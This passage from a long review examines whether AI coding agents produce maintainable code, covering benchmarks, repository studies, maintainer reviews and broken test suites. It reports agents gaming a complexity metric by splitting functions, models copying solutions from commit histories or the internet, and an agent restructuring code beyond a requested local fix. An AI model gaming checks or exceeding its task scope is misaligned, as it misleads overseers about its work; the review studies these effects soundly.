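Both versions pass the tests. The template needs no change when the program starts using another type of number, but it is less strict, because it accepts anything C++ can combine with a plus sign, including two pieces of text. Some developers might reasonably prefer four explicit lines for a function this simple. The example is a better illustration of a check that enforces one design than of seriously bad code.

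In another task, the agent must add a short way of writing a search filter, such as `status=open, priority=3`. It is supposed to reuse the project's existing code for interpreting and validating filters. The check searches for signs of a second implementation, including error messages repeated outside the validation files and calls to standard functions that convert text to numbers. No set-up passed this task. Because the check searches for specific text, it could miss a duplicate written another way or reject an unusual but sound solution. Zhu and colleagues tried to reduce this risk by testing each check on intended solutions, shortcuts and near misses.

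The 23 set-ups solved 36.2% of the tasks on average. The best two, GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6 working as agents, each solved 12 of 21 tasks (57.1%). The set-ups solved 53.5% of tasks with a single change and 20.6% of those with several steps. They did worst at keeping modules from depending on each other unnecessarily, succeeding in two of 46 attempts.

These scores also include ordinary failures, since 244 of the 483 attempts did not build or failed the behaviour tests. Agents could read the project but not run commands, so they could not compile their code and fix errors as they normally would. Another 175 attempts passed everything, and 64 passed the behaviour tests but failed the structural check. About 27% of the working solutions therefore had the structural fault that the task was designed to reveal.

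The count of 64 is uncertain. The paper's list of tasks gives 13 structural failures for `add` instead of 17, and its counts total only 32. Each set-up also attempted each task just once.

### A profile of 73 models

Huang, Mahmud and colleagues, a different team from the one that studied crewAI, took the opposite approach in *Beyond Functional Correctness* (October 2026). They ran general-purpose tools on 65,663 Python programs that 73 models had written for LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems. The tools were the code checkers Pylint and SonarQube, and Radon, which calculates complexity and the Maintainability Index. The models they report in detail include OpenAI's o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer models have since replaced.

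Programs from different models differed most in size, complexity and maintainability findings, even among those that passed their tests. Reliability findings varied less, and there were almost no security findings, since short contest programs rarely need to open files or handle passwords. Programs that passed were longer on average than those that failed, partly because some failed programs were incomplete. The passing programs also had a better Maintainability Index and fewer SonarQube maintainability findings.

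Program length had a large effect on the results. For passing programs by Qwen3-235B-A22B, the average number of Pylint findings rose from 5.2 on easy problems to 13.9 on hard ones, but the number per 100 lines fell from 45.7 to 33.8.

Dividing by length can also reverse a ranking. On the hard problems each model solved, Gemini 2.5 Pro's programs averaged 16.0 findings and Claude Opus 4's averaged 12.4. But Claude's programs were shorter, so they had more findings per 100 lines (45.3, against 41.2 for Gemini). A maintainer would probably rather have the shorter program with fewer findings, but a rate per line makes it look worse. The same objection applies to Kadam's count of problems per thousand lines. Neither comparison between the two models is perfectly fair, since they did not solve exactly the same problems.

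The Maintainability Index was sensitive to comments. On easy problems, passing programs by o3 and DeepSeek-R1 had almost the same length and complexity, but o3 scored 82 and DeepSeek-R1 scored 65. The o3 programs averaged 3.6 comment lines, and the DeepSeek-R1 programs had almost none. Radon adds a bonus for comments to the usual formula, which probably explains most of the difference. A comment that only restates the code earns the same bonus as a helpful one.

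For most models, the largest group of Pylint findings concerned style conventions, which may matter little in a short contest program that nobody will maintain. Huang and colleagues therefore treat their results as descriptions of how models write, not as a ranking of quality, and propose comparing such findings with developers' judgments and actual maintenance effort.

### Whether better scores mean better code

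Cyclomatic complexity measures branching accurately, but *Measuring What Matters in the Age of AI* (2026) concludes that nobody has validated it as a measure of maintainability. Researchers have long disagreed about how well structural metrics predict maintenance effort or defects, and the results vary with the language, the project and the study design.

Some well-regarded projects score badly for understandable reasons. Hugging Face's Transformers, a widely used collection of AI models, has a verbosity of 0.45, about the same as the average agent program in *SlopCodeBench*. Transformers keeps a separate implementation for each family of models, so many files repeat one another. Changing all of them is laborious, but developers can change one family without affecting the rest. SciPy, a mature scientific library, has low verbosity but an erosion score of 0.44, well above the human average.

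Spreading complexity across more functions does not necessarily help either. In *Conserved amount, negotiable placement*, Sagenschneider (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 add the same 60 business rules to two versions of a web application. In one, the agent added each rule to an existing function. In the other, it made each rule a new function connected to the rest. Across ten runs of each version under five sets of working conditions, total complexity varied by 7% to 20%, depending on the metric, but its distribution differed. Measures of comprehension, cost and time were all better for the codebase with more concentrated complexity, which is the arrangement that erosion penalises. The result may not apply widely, because the study used a single application and one of the two versions relied on a framework from Sagenschneider's own company.

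#### When the agent sees the metric

A metric becomes less informative once an agent is trying to improve it. Chapados, Gagné and Dziri (2026) measured this effect in *Metrics-in-the-Loop*. After each change to the code, their software listed the functions the agent had just changed whose complexity was above 6, and asked the agent to bring them under that limit. A comparison group received the same general instructions without the measurements.

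On 35 problems from *SlopCodeBench*, the reports almost eliminated erosion. With the general instructions alone, erosion ended at 0.70 for GPT-6 Luna, 0.53 for GLM-5.3 Flash and 0.43 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. With the reports, it ended below 0.01 for all three. Claude Haiku 5.5's erosion was only 0.05 with the general instructions, so there was little left for the reports to reduce.

To find out how much of this came from splitting functions, Chapados and colleagues took every eligible function in both groups that was called from only one place, put its code back into the caller, and measured erosion again. For GPT-6 Luna, GLM and DeepSeek, only 8% to 18% of the original difference remained.

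The other 82% to 92% was not all gaming, because the test undid useful splits along with arbitrary ones. Moving a distinct step out of a long function into a well-named one can make the code easier to read, even if only one place calls the new function. Total branching also fell by 14% to 21%, so the agents had simplified some of the code, but a near-zero erosion score greatly exaggerated how much.

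The code scored as cleaner, but its correctness on hidden tests did not change detectably for any model. One analysis that combined the models suggested a small loss of correctness on *SlopCodeBench* when agents received reports on both complexity and test coverage.

#### Predicting the next change

If erosion makes code harder to extend, agents should have more trouble at the next checkpoint when a program has high erosion. *SlopCodeBench* tests this by correlating several metrics at one checkpoint with the agent's pass rate and cost at the next. A correlation of 0 means no relationship, and 1 or −1 means a perfect one.

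| Metric | Correlation with next pass rate | Correlation with next cost |
|---|---|---|
| Erosion | −0.02 | 0.17 |
| Clone ratio | −0.04 | 0.11 |
| Complexity of the most complex function | −0.12 | 0.36 |
| Lines of code | −0.21 | 0.50 |

Erosion was almost unrelated to whether the agent's next attempt succeeded and only weakly related to what that attempt cost. The number of lines of code predicted both better. Changing the complexity limit to 8 or 12, or giving length a different weight, did not alter this pattern. This doesn't show that longer code causes failures or higher costs, because programs are longest at the late checkpoints, where the agent also has the most earlier requirements to preserve.

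Chapados and colleagues suspect that current benchmarks are too small and too short for good structure to make a difference. That could be true of programs with at most eight checkpoints, but the prediction still needs testing on larger ones. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026), which had agents build on existing code, also found that traditional static metrics generally did not explain differences in maintainability. *Measuring What Matters in the Age of AI* proposes more direct measures of the work, such as how often changes fail, how long a modification takes after something breaks, and how much effort review takes.

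## What repositories show since AI assistants came into use

The repositories of real projects record every change, often over many years, so researchers can check whether code has become more repetitive or more complicated since AI assistants became common. This evidence is observational. Developers chose whether to use AI, so a difference between AI-written code and other code may come from the developers, the projects or the period rather than the AI.

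### Copied and moved lines since 2020

The best-known figures come from GitClear, which sells analytics on developers' work. Its *AI Copilot Code Quality* (2025) covers 211 million lines that developers changed between January 2020 and December 2024. According to LeadDev, an outlet for software engineering managers, the lines come from anonymised private repositories and 25 of the largest open-source projects.

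GitClear sorts each changed line by what the developer did to it. Arc's *Humans do it better* lists seven categories: additions, deletions, moves, updates, text substitutions, duplicates and changes with no effect. DevClass reports that for an earlier edition, the company left out noise such as blank lines and code committed to several branches. In the shop's program, if a developer moves the discount rule from the checkout file to a shared pricing file, the line counts as moved. If they also paste it into the invoice file, the new line counts as a duplicate. GitClear treats moved lines as a sign of reuse, although developers also move lines just to tidy a file.

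Moved lines fell from 25% of changes in 2021 to less than 10%, according to GitClear's *Atlas of Developer Analytics*. According to Maric's blog summary of the 2025 report, copied lines rose from 8.3% in 2021 to 12.3% in 2024, when they outnumbered moved lines for the first time. The drop of about 15 percentage points in moved lines contributed far more to this than the four-point rise in copied lines. LeadDev reports that repeated blocks of five or more lines increased eightfold during 2024, while GitClear advertises "4x more code cloning" on its own page.

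GitClear did not know which of these lines AI had written. It took its yearly figures for AI adoption from surveys by Stack Overflow and JetBrains, according to its slides in LeadDev's *Three Themes of AI Code Sabotage* (2025). The report therefore compares two trends without linking any particular copied block to an AI tool.

LeadDev's *Code maintainability plummets in the AI coding era* (2026) summarises a larger update covering 623 million changes from 2023 to 2026. Duplication rose by 81%, moved code fell by 70%, and changes to code that nobody had touched for a year fell by 74%. Code that hides errors, such as catch-all exception handlers, became 47% more common. William Harding, GitClear's chief executive, found the latest figures somewhat encouraging because duplication had not risen as much as before.

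The 81% rise since 2023 is hard to reconcile with the earlier figure of an eightfold increase in 2024. Both count runs of at least five repeated lines, so the eightfold increase should have made the total rise far greater than 81%. The sample or the definition has probably changed.

According to the update, AI-assisted commits make up a quarter of all commits, which is too few to easily explain the fall in moved code. If those commits contained no moved lines and developers moved code as often as before in the rest, the share of moved lines would fall by 25%, assuming commits of equal size. A 70% fall would require AI-assisted commits to be seven times as large as the others. More likely, some AI-written code is unlabeled, or developers have also changed how they work without AI.

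GitClear has a commercial interest in these results, since managers who worry about code quality are potential customers, but it has also published results that are more favourable to AI. *AI Coding Tools Attract Top Performers* (Harding, 2026) used records from Cursor, GitHub Copilot and Claude Code to compare developers on commercial teams over 2,172 developer-weeks in late 2025. Regular AI users produced 4.2 times as much as non-users on a combined measure of output and 4.1 times as many copied lines, so they copied no more relative to their output. They also wrote four times as much test code.

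However, their churn was 9.4 times as high. Churn is code that developers rewrite or delete soon after writing it, which GitClear's first report (Harding, 2024) defined as within two weeks.

Harding does not credit AI with the fourfold gap in output between regular users and non-users. Regular users produced only about 25% more than in the same weeks a year earlier. If non-users' output stayed level, regular users already produced more than three times as much the year before. Harding suggests that regular users are more often senior developers or startup employees, or that they turn to AI in their busiest weeks. These differences could also account for much of the churn.

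### Finding the AI-written code

A repository does not normally record whether a person or a model wrote a line, so researchers look for traces. In *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) searched GitHub for comments that credited one of 11 AI tools, such as "generated by ChatGPT". Liu and colleagues used commit records that named an AI tool as author or co-author. Huang and colleagues, who studied crewAI, took their pull requests from AIDev, a collection of agents' contributions on GitHub. Cynthia, Muttakin and Roy (2026) also took theirs from AIDev for *Beyond Bug Fixes*.

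| Study | Sample | Sign of AI authorship | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mao and colleagues | 36,855 functions and similar units, and 7,471 whole files | A comment in the code | Older code from the same project, in the same language and of similar size |
| Liu and colleagues | 302,579 commits in 6,299 projects | The commit record | None |
| Huang and colleagues | 3,858 pull requests to Python projects, 617 of them to crewAI | An agent submitted the pull request | People's pull requests |
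| Cynthia and colleagues | 1,210 accepted bug fixes in 206 Python projects | An agent submitted the pull request | None |

Labels that mark code as AI-written are mostly right. Mao and colleagues checked 100 labelled functions and 100 labelled files by hand, and found 87 of the function labels and 98 of the file labels correct. Liu and colleagues confirmed the labels on 99 of 100 commits. But unlabelled code may also be AI-written, because many developers use AI without saying so. Liu and colleagues left out a human comparison for this reason. Mao and colleagues took their human code from before the first labelled AI commit in each project.

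#### Duplication and complexity

The two studies that compare duplication in AI-written and human-written code reached opposite results. Huang and colleagues found that new functions written by agents resembled existing code about twice as much as those written by people. Mao and colleagues found that 14.3% of lines in AI-written files were duplicates, compared with 27.6% in human-written files.

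The two studies' results may differ partly because they measured different things. Mao and colleagues used a clone detector that looks for repeated text, so it would miss the reworded copies that Huang and colleagues' similarity score was meant to catch. The kind of AI use also differs. Most of the comments in Mao and colleagues' sample named general-purpose models such as ChatGPT, so much of the code may have been requested in a chat and then placed in the project by a developer. An agent that edits the project itself may duplicate code at a different rate.

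Each method also has a bias. For each AI sample, Mao and colleagues chose up to two human samples from nearby folders, and neighbouring files are likely to repeat each other's code. When they repeated the analysis with one human sample per AI sample, the human code still had more duplication between files. The similarity score tends to be higher for pull requests that add more functions.

Both studies found little difference in size and complexity. Mao and colleagues compared the code on 77 measures. Many of the structural differences were statistically significant, but nearly all were tiny. In Huang and colleagues' wider sample, agents added an average of 23.8 lines per changed file and people added 23.0. Only 11 of about 22,300 file changes added highly complex code, five by agents and six by people.

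#### Warnings from automatic checkers

Mao and colleagues ran the code checker CodeQL on AI-written and human-written code. They got 10.0 warnings per thousand lines for the AI code and 13.6 for the human code, but the rates of high-risk warnings were about equal.

Liu and colleagues ran checkers on the code before and after each commit to count the problems that AI removed as well as those it added. About 9% of commits introduced at least one problem. The commits fixed 439,817 code smells, which are maintainability problems such as unused variables, and introduced 432,748, a net reduction of about one per 43 commits. But they introduced about one and a half times as many security problems as they fixed.

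Of the trackable problems, 22.7% were still present in the latest version of the project. Without a comparable figure for human-written code, it is impossible to tell whether that is high. The number of unresolved problems had passed 100,000 by February 2026, but it would have grown anyway as developers made more commits with AI.

Cynthia and colleagues found that 190 of 1,210 bug fixes by AI agents, or 16%, added new findings from the checker SonarQube. They write that agents' fixes "frequently introduce" quality problems, but this figure suggests a milder description. Cursor looked worst, with 331 findings in 40 fixes, but 233 of those came from a single pull request. Once they divided the findings by the number of changed lines, the differences between the five agents were no longer statistically significant. The most common finding was text repeated in the code instead of stored once.

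#### Later changes and bug fixes

Another way to judge code is by how soon somebody has to change it. Mao and colleagues found little difference in the first week between files in AI-related commits and those in human ones. Over 30 and 90 days, the AI-related files went through more changes, by more people, and took longer to settle. A minority of commits accounted for most of this. The comparison may be uneven, because the human commits came from periods when the project's size was fairly stable, and code probably changes less at such times.

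*Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) found that 4.5% of agents' accepted pull requests needed a confirmed fix within 30 days, 1.62 times the rate for people's. The human rate was therefore about 2.8%, a difference of fewer than two fixes per hundred pull requests.

*Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) reports a result that favours AI. All three agents it examined made the last change to a file before a person fixed a bug in it less often than their share of commits would predict. An agent that makes 30% of a project's commits would be expected by chance to make about 30% of those last changes. Claude Code's share was 0.33 times the expected level, which would be about 10% in this example. The ratio was 0.38 for OpenHands and 0.56 for Aider.

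This is only indirect evidence about who caused the bugs. The last change to a file is often not the one that broke it, and the measure counts only bugs that people fixed, which excludes any that an agent introduced and later repaired.

### Projects that adopted Cursor

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) followed whole projects before and after they adopted Cursor. Teams can store instructions for Cursor in a file in the repository, and the researchers took the first commit of such a file as the date of adoption. They found 806 projects that had adopted Cursor, mostly between August 2024 and March 2025, and compared them with 1,380 projects that had no Cursor files, used the same programming languages and had shown similar activity over the preceding months.

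He and colleagues use a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose complexity rises from 100 to 160 in projects that adopt Cursor, and from 100 to 120 in similar projects over the same months. The adopters' increase is 60, but 20 of that would probably have happened anyway, so the estimated effect is 40. This works only if the two groups would have followed similar trends without Cursor. Nobody can check that for the months after adoption, but the researchers found no significant difference between the groups' trends in the months before it.

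| Measure | Average change after adoption | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Lines added | +28.6% | Two months |
| Commits | +2.6%, not significant | Higher in the first two months only |
| Checker warnings | +30.3% | Throughout the six months plotted |
| Complexity | +41.6% | Throughout the six months plotted |
| Share of duplicated lines | +7.0%, not significant | No clear change |

In the first month, adopters added three to five times as many lines of code as they otherwise would have. After two months they were no longer adding code faster, but the warnings and complexity remained.

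Much of the lasting increase comes from projects having more code. He and colleagues measured each project's total complexity, which goes up whenever developers add functions with branches. In a second statistical model that accounted for each project's size, Cursor had no detectable effect on warnings and raised complexity by 9%. The 9% is the better estimate of how much more complex the code became for its size.

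The abstract of *Speed at the Cost of Quality* names warnings and complexity as major factors in the later slowdown, but they can explain only part of it. According to the second model, complexity would have to increase roughly threefold to cancel the gain in speed, and it rose by 42%. The paper acknowledges this and suggests that many developers also grew frustrated with Cursor and stopped using it. Projects did remain faster in months when developers were still editing their Cursor instructions. But a month with such an edit has at least one commit by definition, so the comparison favours active months.

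The projects without Cursor files may also have used AI. Of the 806 adopters, 382 had files suggesting they also used another AI tool, most often GitHub Copilot, and the estimated effects were somewhat larger among the other adopters. The study therefore measures the effect of adding Cursor to ordinary practice in 2024 and 2025, which already included some AI. Much more capable models have since replaced the ones those teams used.

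### Whether AI caused the rise in duplication

GitClear's figures show that copying increased while AI assistants spread. Other changes could have produced the same pattern, or made the effect of AI look smaller than it was:

| Complication | How it could mislead | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Time trends | Duplication might have risen anyway, for example because a popular framework requires repetitive code | A comparison group from the same months |
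| Which projects adopt AI | Young, fast-moving projects may copy more and also adopt AI sooner | Comparing each project or developer with its own past |
| Unlabelled AI code | The "human" group contains AI-written code, which hides part of the difference | Human code from before the project used AI |
| More code of every kind | A project that doubles in size has more copies even if its habits stay the same | Rates per line, or samples of equal size |
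| Changes in team practice | A team may relax its code review in the same month as it adopts AI | Assigning AI at random |

The share of changed lines that are moved can fall even when developers refactor as much as before. Suppose they move 25 of every 100 lines they change. If AI helps them add another 150 lines and they still move 25, the share falls from 25% to 10%, which matches the fall GitClear reported. The project would, however, have more code to keep in order with the same amount of refactoring. Extra new code cannot explain the rise in copying in the same way, because it would lower the share of copied lines.

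It is also unclear whether AI makes individual commits larger. In *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, a small sample of OpenHands commits added a median of 52 lines, compared with 28 for human commits in the same projects. Mao and colleagues, however, found that commits with AI-labelled code were smaller than human ones. Counts of problems per commit, such as those of Liu and colleagues, are therefore hard to compare between studies.

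Researchers cannot easily avoid both time trends and unlabelled AI code. Code written before AI assistants is almost certainly human, but it is also older, so a difference could reflect the project's age or a change in programming fashion. Mao and colleagues accepted that problem. Comparing code from the same months avoids it, but some of the supposedly human code may come from a model, as in the comparisons by Huang and colleagues and by He and colleagues. Comparisons of pull requests have a further problem because teams may give agents different tasks from the ones they keep for themselves.

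The Cursor study accounts best for time trends and differences between projects, and it gives little support to the claim that AI greatly increased duplication. It estimates a 7% rise, with a margin of error from a fall of about 2% to a rise of about 17%. Its figures come from SonarQube, which usually ignores repeats shorter than ten statements, whereas GitClear counts blocks of five lines, so the study could have missed an increase in short copies. It also found signs of a modest rise among the heaviest users. Still, even a 17% increase would be far below the fourfold or eightfold increase that GitClear reported.

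The evidence that AI raised complexity is stronger, but a change in team practice could have contributed. A team might install Cursor because it is about to build a large new feature. The feature would then partly explain both the burst of new code and the lasting complexity, and the matching could not correct for this if the team's earlier activity did not reflect the plan. To separate the tool's effect from the effect of the reasons for adopting it, researchers have to assign AI use at random, as some controlled experiments on later changes do.

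## Whether maintainers would accept the code

A patch is mergeable if the project's maintainers would accept it into the main code. They decide this when they review the pull request, before the repository's history can show what became of the code. They know the project's conventions and plans, and they have to do the extra work if the code is hard to change. A maintainer who rejects a patch because it copies an existing function is still guessing about future changes, but with more information than a static metric can provide.

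However, maintainers also reject patches for reasons other than poor maintainability, such as when a patch doesn't work, breaks something else or lacks tests. Standards also differ between projects, so one may accept a patch that another would reject. A rejection rate is therefore hard to interpret without the reasons for the rejections.

### Patches that passed the tests

In March 2026 METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, published a study of patches that had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified. It recruited four active maintainers of projects in the benchmark: two from scikit-learn (a machine-learning library), one from Sphinx (a documentation tool) and one from pytest (a testing tool). They reviewed 296 patches written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The study covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 issues.

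The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, as they normally do, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. They accepted the patch or requested changes, and gave their main reason. Unlike in ordinary review, they did not have the projects' automatic checks, because the patches applied to old versions of the code. METR also told them to ignore missing tests, since nobody had asked the agents to write any, and this made the review more lenient.

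METR mixed in 47 of the original human patches, all of which the projects had merged at the time. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR took this as a sign of how strict or inconsistent the reviewing was, and divided every model's result by it:

adjusted rate = share accepted ÷ 0.68

A model with 34% of its patches accepted therefore gets an adjusted rate of 50%. Patches that had failed the tests counted as rejected.

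After this adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate averaged 24.2 percentage points below the test score, compared with 34.9 points without it. Together, the two gaps imply that the agents passed the tests on about 58% of the issues, and that maintainers would have accepted patches for about 23%, or 33% after adjustment. On those figures, maintainers would still reject about 42% of the patches that passed the tests, even after the adjustment. METR rounds this up to "roughly half" in its summary.

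The adjustment assumes that the reviewers rejected good AI patches as often as good human ones. The comparison also favours the human patches, which were usually final versions that had already been through review, and which a maintainer might have recognised. But objections to minor details do not explain the gap. When METR counted every patch rated more than 80% of the way to being mergeable as a success, the models' adjusted scores were again about half their test scores.

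The gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had only one reviewer each, so we can't tell whether their larger gaps reflect stricter projects or stricter reviewers.

#### Why the maintainers said no

The maintainers could give three main reasons for rejecting a patch: it did not properly solve the issue, it broke other code, or its quality was too low, for example because it was wordy or ignored the project's standards. The Decoder stressed that many rejections were for basic functional errors. Those patches were faulty even though they had passed the tests. The finding that half would not be merged therefore does not by itself measure maintainability.

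The mix of reasons for rejection varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more of its passing patches functionally wrong. With Opus 4, many attempts that would have failed the tests with earlier models failed only on quality. Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly in code quality. GPT-5 was substantially weaker on quality than the Anthropic models, so models with similar test scores can write code of quite different quality.

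In METR's study, each agent had one attempt and no feedback, while a human contributor usually gets comments and revises. METR therefore doesn't claim that agents are incapable of passing review, and it thinks better prompting could fix many of the quality problems. The newest model in the study, Sonnet 4.5, is well behind current models.

Acceptance by maintainers rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, which suggests that the gap may have been widening, but the evidence is weak. The standard error is 5.5 points. The difference shrinks to 4.1 points (standard error 12.1) when only models that led the field at their release are included, and in scikit-learn the trend went the other way.

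An earlier pilot, METR's *Research Update* (2025), had suggested a similar conclusion from much less data. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks in two large projects and passed the human developers' tests 38% of the time. METR staff then read 15 of the model's pull requests and judged none mergeable as they stood. Four of the 15 had passed the tests, and METR estimated that these needed 26 minutes of repair on average, about a third of the time the original work took. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, a fault that reviewers in the later study were told to overlook.

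### When the tests are wrong

For its 2026 figures, METR assumed that a patch that fails the tests would also fail review. It checked this assumption on 31 failing patches for 27 issues and found one issue where a valid patch had failed the tests.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives a worse assessment. OpenAI took 138 problems that its model o3 did not consistently solve in 64 attempts, and had at least six software engineers examine each. They found serious flaws in the tests or description of 59.4% of these problems, which means that at least about 16% of the whole benchmark is flawed. The two results can both be right, since OpenAI chose problems that models kept failing, and faulty tests often cause such failures.

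In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests insisted on details that the agent could not know. One issue asked pylint, the code checker, to read Python's type annotations when it draws diagrams. The human developer had written a helper function called `get_annotation`, and the hidden tests import it by name:

```python
from pylint.pyreverse.utils import get_annotation
```

An agent that solves the problem but gives its function a different name from the one the tests use fails before any test of behaviour runs. In another 18.8% of cases, the tests covered more than the description asked for. For example, one human patch fixed three faults in a mathematical function, but the agent was told about only one and had to pass the tests for all three.

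OpenAI also found that every leading model it probed could reproduce parts of some human fixes or problem descriptions from memory. This complicates mergeability studies too, because a model that has memorized the patch the maintainers accepted can produce mergeable code without exercising any judgment about the project.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, in its place. According to Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*, people had checked the tests for relevance and unstable results. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* later estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken, and withdraws the recommendation. Some tests are too strict, some check things the prompt leaves out, some prompts are misleading, and some tests are so thin that an incomplete fix passes. The best score on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If that estimate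 is right, the top model must have passed many of the broken tasks, since solving only the sound ones would give a score of about 70%. The tests may have been lenient, or the model may have guessed or remembered what was wanted. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that Artificial Analysis, which ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories.

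Weak tests are the most important flaw here because they lead to patches that maintainers reject for not working. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* (2026) describes a Northwestern University experiment on 112 real security bugs. Security benchmarks often check only whether the input that used to crash a program still crashes it. The newest Claude model tested stopped the crash about 90% of the time, but only about 61% of its patches passed the tests that the maintainers had written for the real fix. One patch for the PHP language stopped the crash by raising an error whenever the input looked unusual, which also blocked some calls that PHP is supposed to handle.

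### FrontierCode: writing the maintainer's judgment down

Asking maintainers to review every patch is slow and has to be repeated for each new model. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) tried to record the maintainers' standards once, in a form that software can apply. They work at Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin. Maintainers of 36 well-known open-source projects helped build 150 tasks and spent more than 40 hours on each. The agent being tested gets a short description of the job and the project's guidelines on testing, formatting and style, much as a new contributor would.

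The benchmark grades a patch on six axes:

| Axis | How the benchmark checks it |
|---|---|
| Does the patch solve the problem? | Hidden tests, which a model may first adapt to the patch |
| Does it break anything else? | Commands such as the project's existing test suite |
| Does it build and meet the formatting rules? | The project's own build and lint commands |
| Do the agent's own tests test anything? | Runs them on the old code, where they should fail |
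| Does it stay within scope? | Limits on which files change and by how much |
| Is the code well designed and readable? | A model compares the patch with a written criterion |

The adapted tests handle cases like `get_annotation`. If an agent has given its function a different name, a model changes the name in the tests to match before they run. This allows more than one design to pass, but a careless edit by the model could hide a real fault.

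Running the agent's tests on the old code catches tests that would pass whatever the agent did. For the shop's empty-order fault, a useful test fails on the old code and passes on the new. A test that only orders one book passes on both, so it can't show whether the fix works. The check is less informative when the patch adds a new function, because any test that calls the function will fail on the old code, where it doesn't exist.

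To keep a patch in scope, the maintainer can list the files it may or may not touch, cap the number of changed lines, and have a model check that the changes stay inside, say, one function.

#### How a good patch can score zero

Each criterion is either a blocker, which would make a maintainer refuse the patch, or a non-blocker, which is desirable but wouldn't hold it up. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise its score is the weighted share of the criteria it meets. Here is an invented rubric for the empty-order fix, with two patches:

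| Criterion | Type | Weight | Patch A | Patch B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden tests pass | Blocker | 4 | Yes | Yes |
| Existing tests and linter pass | Blocker | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Only the pricing file and its tests change | Blocker | 1 | Yes | No |
| The agent's new test fails on the old code | Non-blocker | 1 | No | Yes |
| The code is easy to read | Non-blocker | 2 | No | Yes |

Patch A is clumsy and has no useful test, but it clears every blocker and scores 7 out of 10. Patch B is correct, tidy and well tested, and it meets criteria worth 9 of the 10 points. It still scores zero because it fails a blocker by reorganising the invoice code, which nobody had asked for.

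Maintainers have good reasons to be strict about scope. *ANCHOR* (2026), which studies whether agents respect such limits, gives the example of an agent that is told to keep a change local but restructures neighbouring modules while fixing a bug in one file. The fix is then riskier to copy into an older release. But a limit on files can also discourage the cleanup that makes code maintainable. For example, an agent has to edit both the checkout and the invoice to merge the two copies of the shop's discount rule. The usefulness of the check therefore depends on whether the maintainer has set a sensible limit for that task.

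An average score also doesn't show how many patches cleared the blockers. A score of 45% could mean that half the patches cleared them and averaged 90%, or that nearly all did and averaged about 50%. Cognition publishes the share that clear the blockers separately, which helps readers interpret the average.

#### The LOG_WARNING task

One FrontierCode task comes close to testing maintainability alone. It involves jsonschema, a C++ tool that printed warnings from many places in its code. The agent had to write a function, `LOG_WARNING()`, that puts "warning:" in front of a message and sends it to standard error (the channel programs use for error messages), and then use it for every warning in the program.

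Some warnings run over several lines. In outline, with shortened messages:

```cpp
// what the maintainer required
LOG_WARNING() << "This removes the identifiers.\n"
              << "Other tools may need them.\n";

// what Claude Opus 4.8 wrote
LOG_WARNING() << "This removes the identifiers.\n";
std::cerr     << "Other tools may need them.\n";
```

`std::cerr` is C++'s standard error stream, and `LOG_WARNING()` writes to it too. Both versions therefore print the same text, and no test of the program's output could distinguish them. But if a maintainer later makes `LOG_WARNING()` write to a log file, the first version will send the whole message there, while the second will send only the first line and leave the rest on the screen. Someone then has to find each leftover line.

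Opus 4.8 consistently chose the second version and failed because the maintainer had made that choice a blocker. The criterion seems fair, since the task required using the function for every warning and the second line is part of a warning. But a score of zero is harsher than real code review, where a human contributor would get a one-line comment and fix the problem in minutes.

#### Scores, and who publishes them

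When FrontierCode appeared in June 2026, Opus 4.8 led with 13.4% on the 50 hardest tasks, 34.3% on the 100 hardest and 51.8% on all 150. GPT-5.5 had 6.3% on the hardest set. Cognition then issued version 1.1, which, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, gives a zero to any run that looked up the solution on the internet. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced a harder set of tasks in October and compares the two:

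| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |

Scores fell between the columns because the new tasks require larger changes and have 43% more blockers, so there are more ways to score zero. The gap between Opus 5.5 and Kimi K3 has grown from about 10 points to 28, which suggests that the older version overstated the weaker models' ability.

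Version 2.0 also puts more weight on thoroughness, meaning requirements that the agent can be expected to work out for itself. If the same bug exists in a similar place nearby, the agent should fix both, so a patch that stops the invoice crashing on an empty order but leaves the checkout broken would fail. This requirement is in tension with the scope checks, because the agent has to judge from a short request which nearby code the maintainer wants fixed and which to leave alone. Part of the drop in scores therefore reflects incomplete fixes rather than code that is hard to maintain.

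Cognition has a commercial interest in the message that working code is no longer enough, and outsiders can't inspect most of its evidence. It keeps the tasks private so that models can't train on them, which is a sound reason given what OpenAI found, but critics can't check the rubrics either. The launch post is also careless with its main accuracy claim. In one place it says FrontierCode has an 81% lower false positive rate than SWE-Bench Pro, which would mean that it wrongly passes fewer bad solutions. In another it claims 81% fewer misclassifications than "other leading benchmarks", which would also include good solutions wrongly failed and compare FrontierCode with more than one benchmark. The same number is unlikely to be right for both claims.

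### Rules that live in review comments

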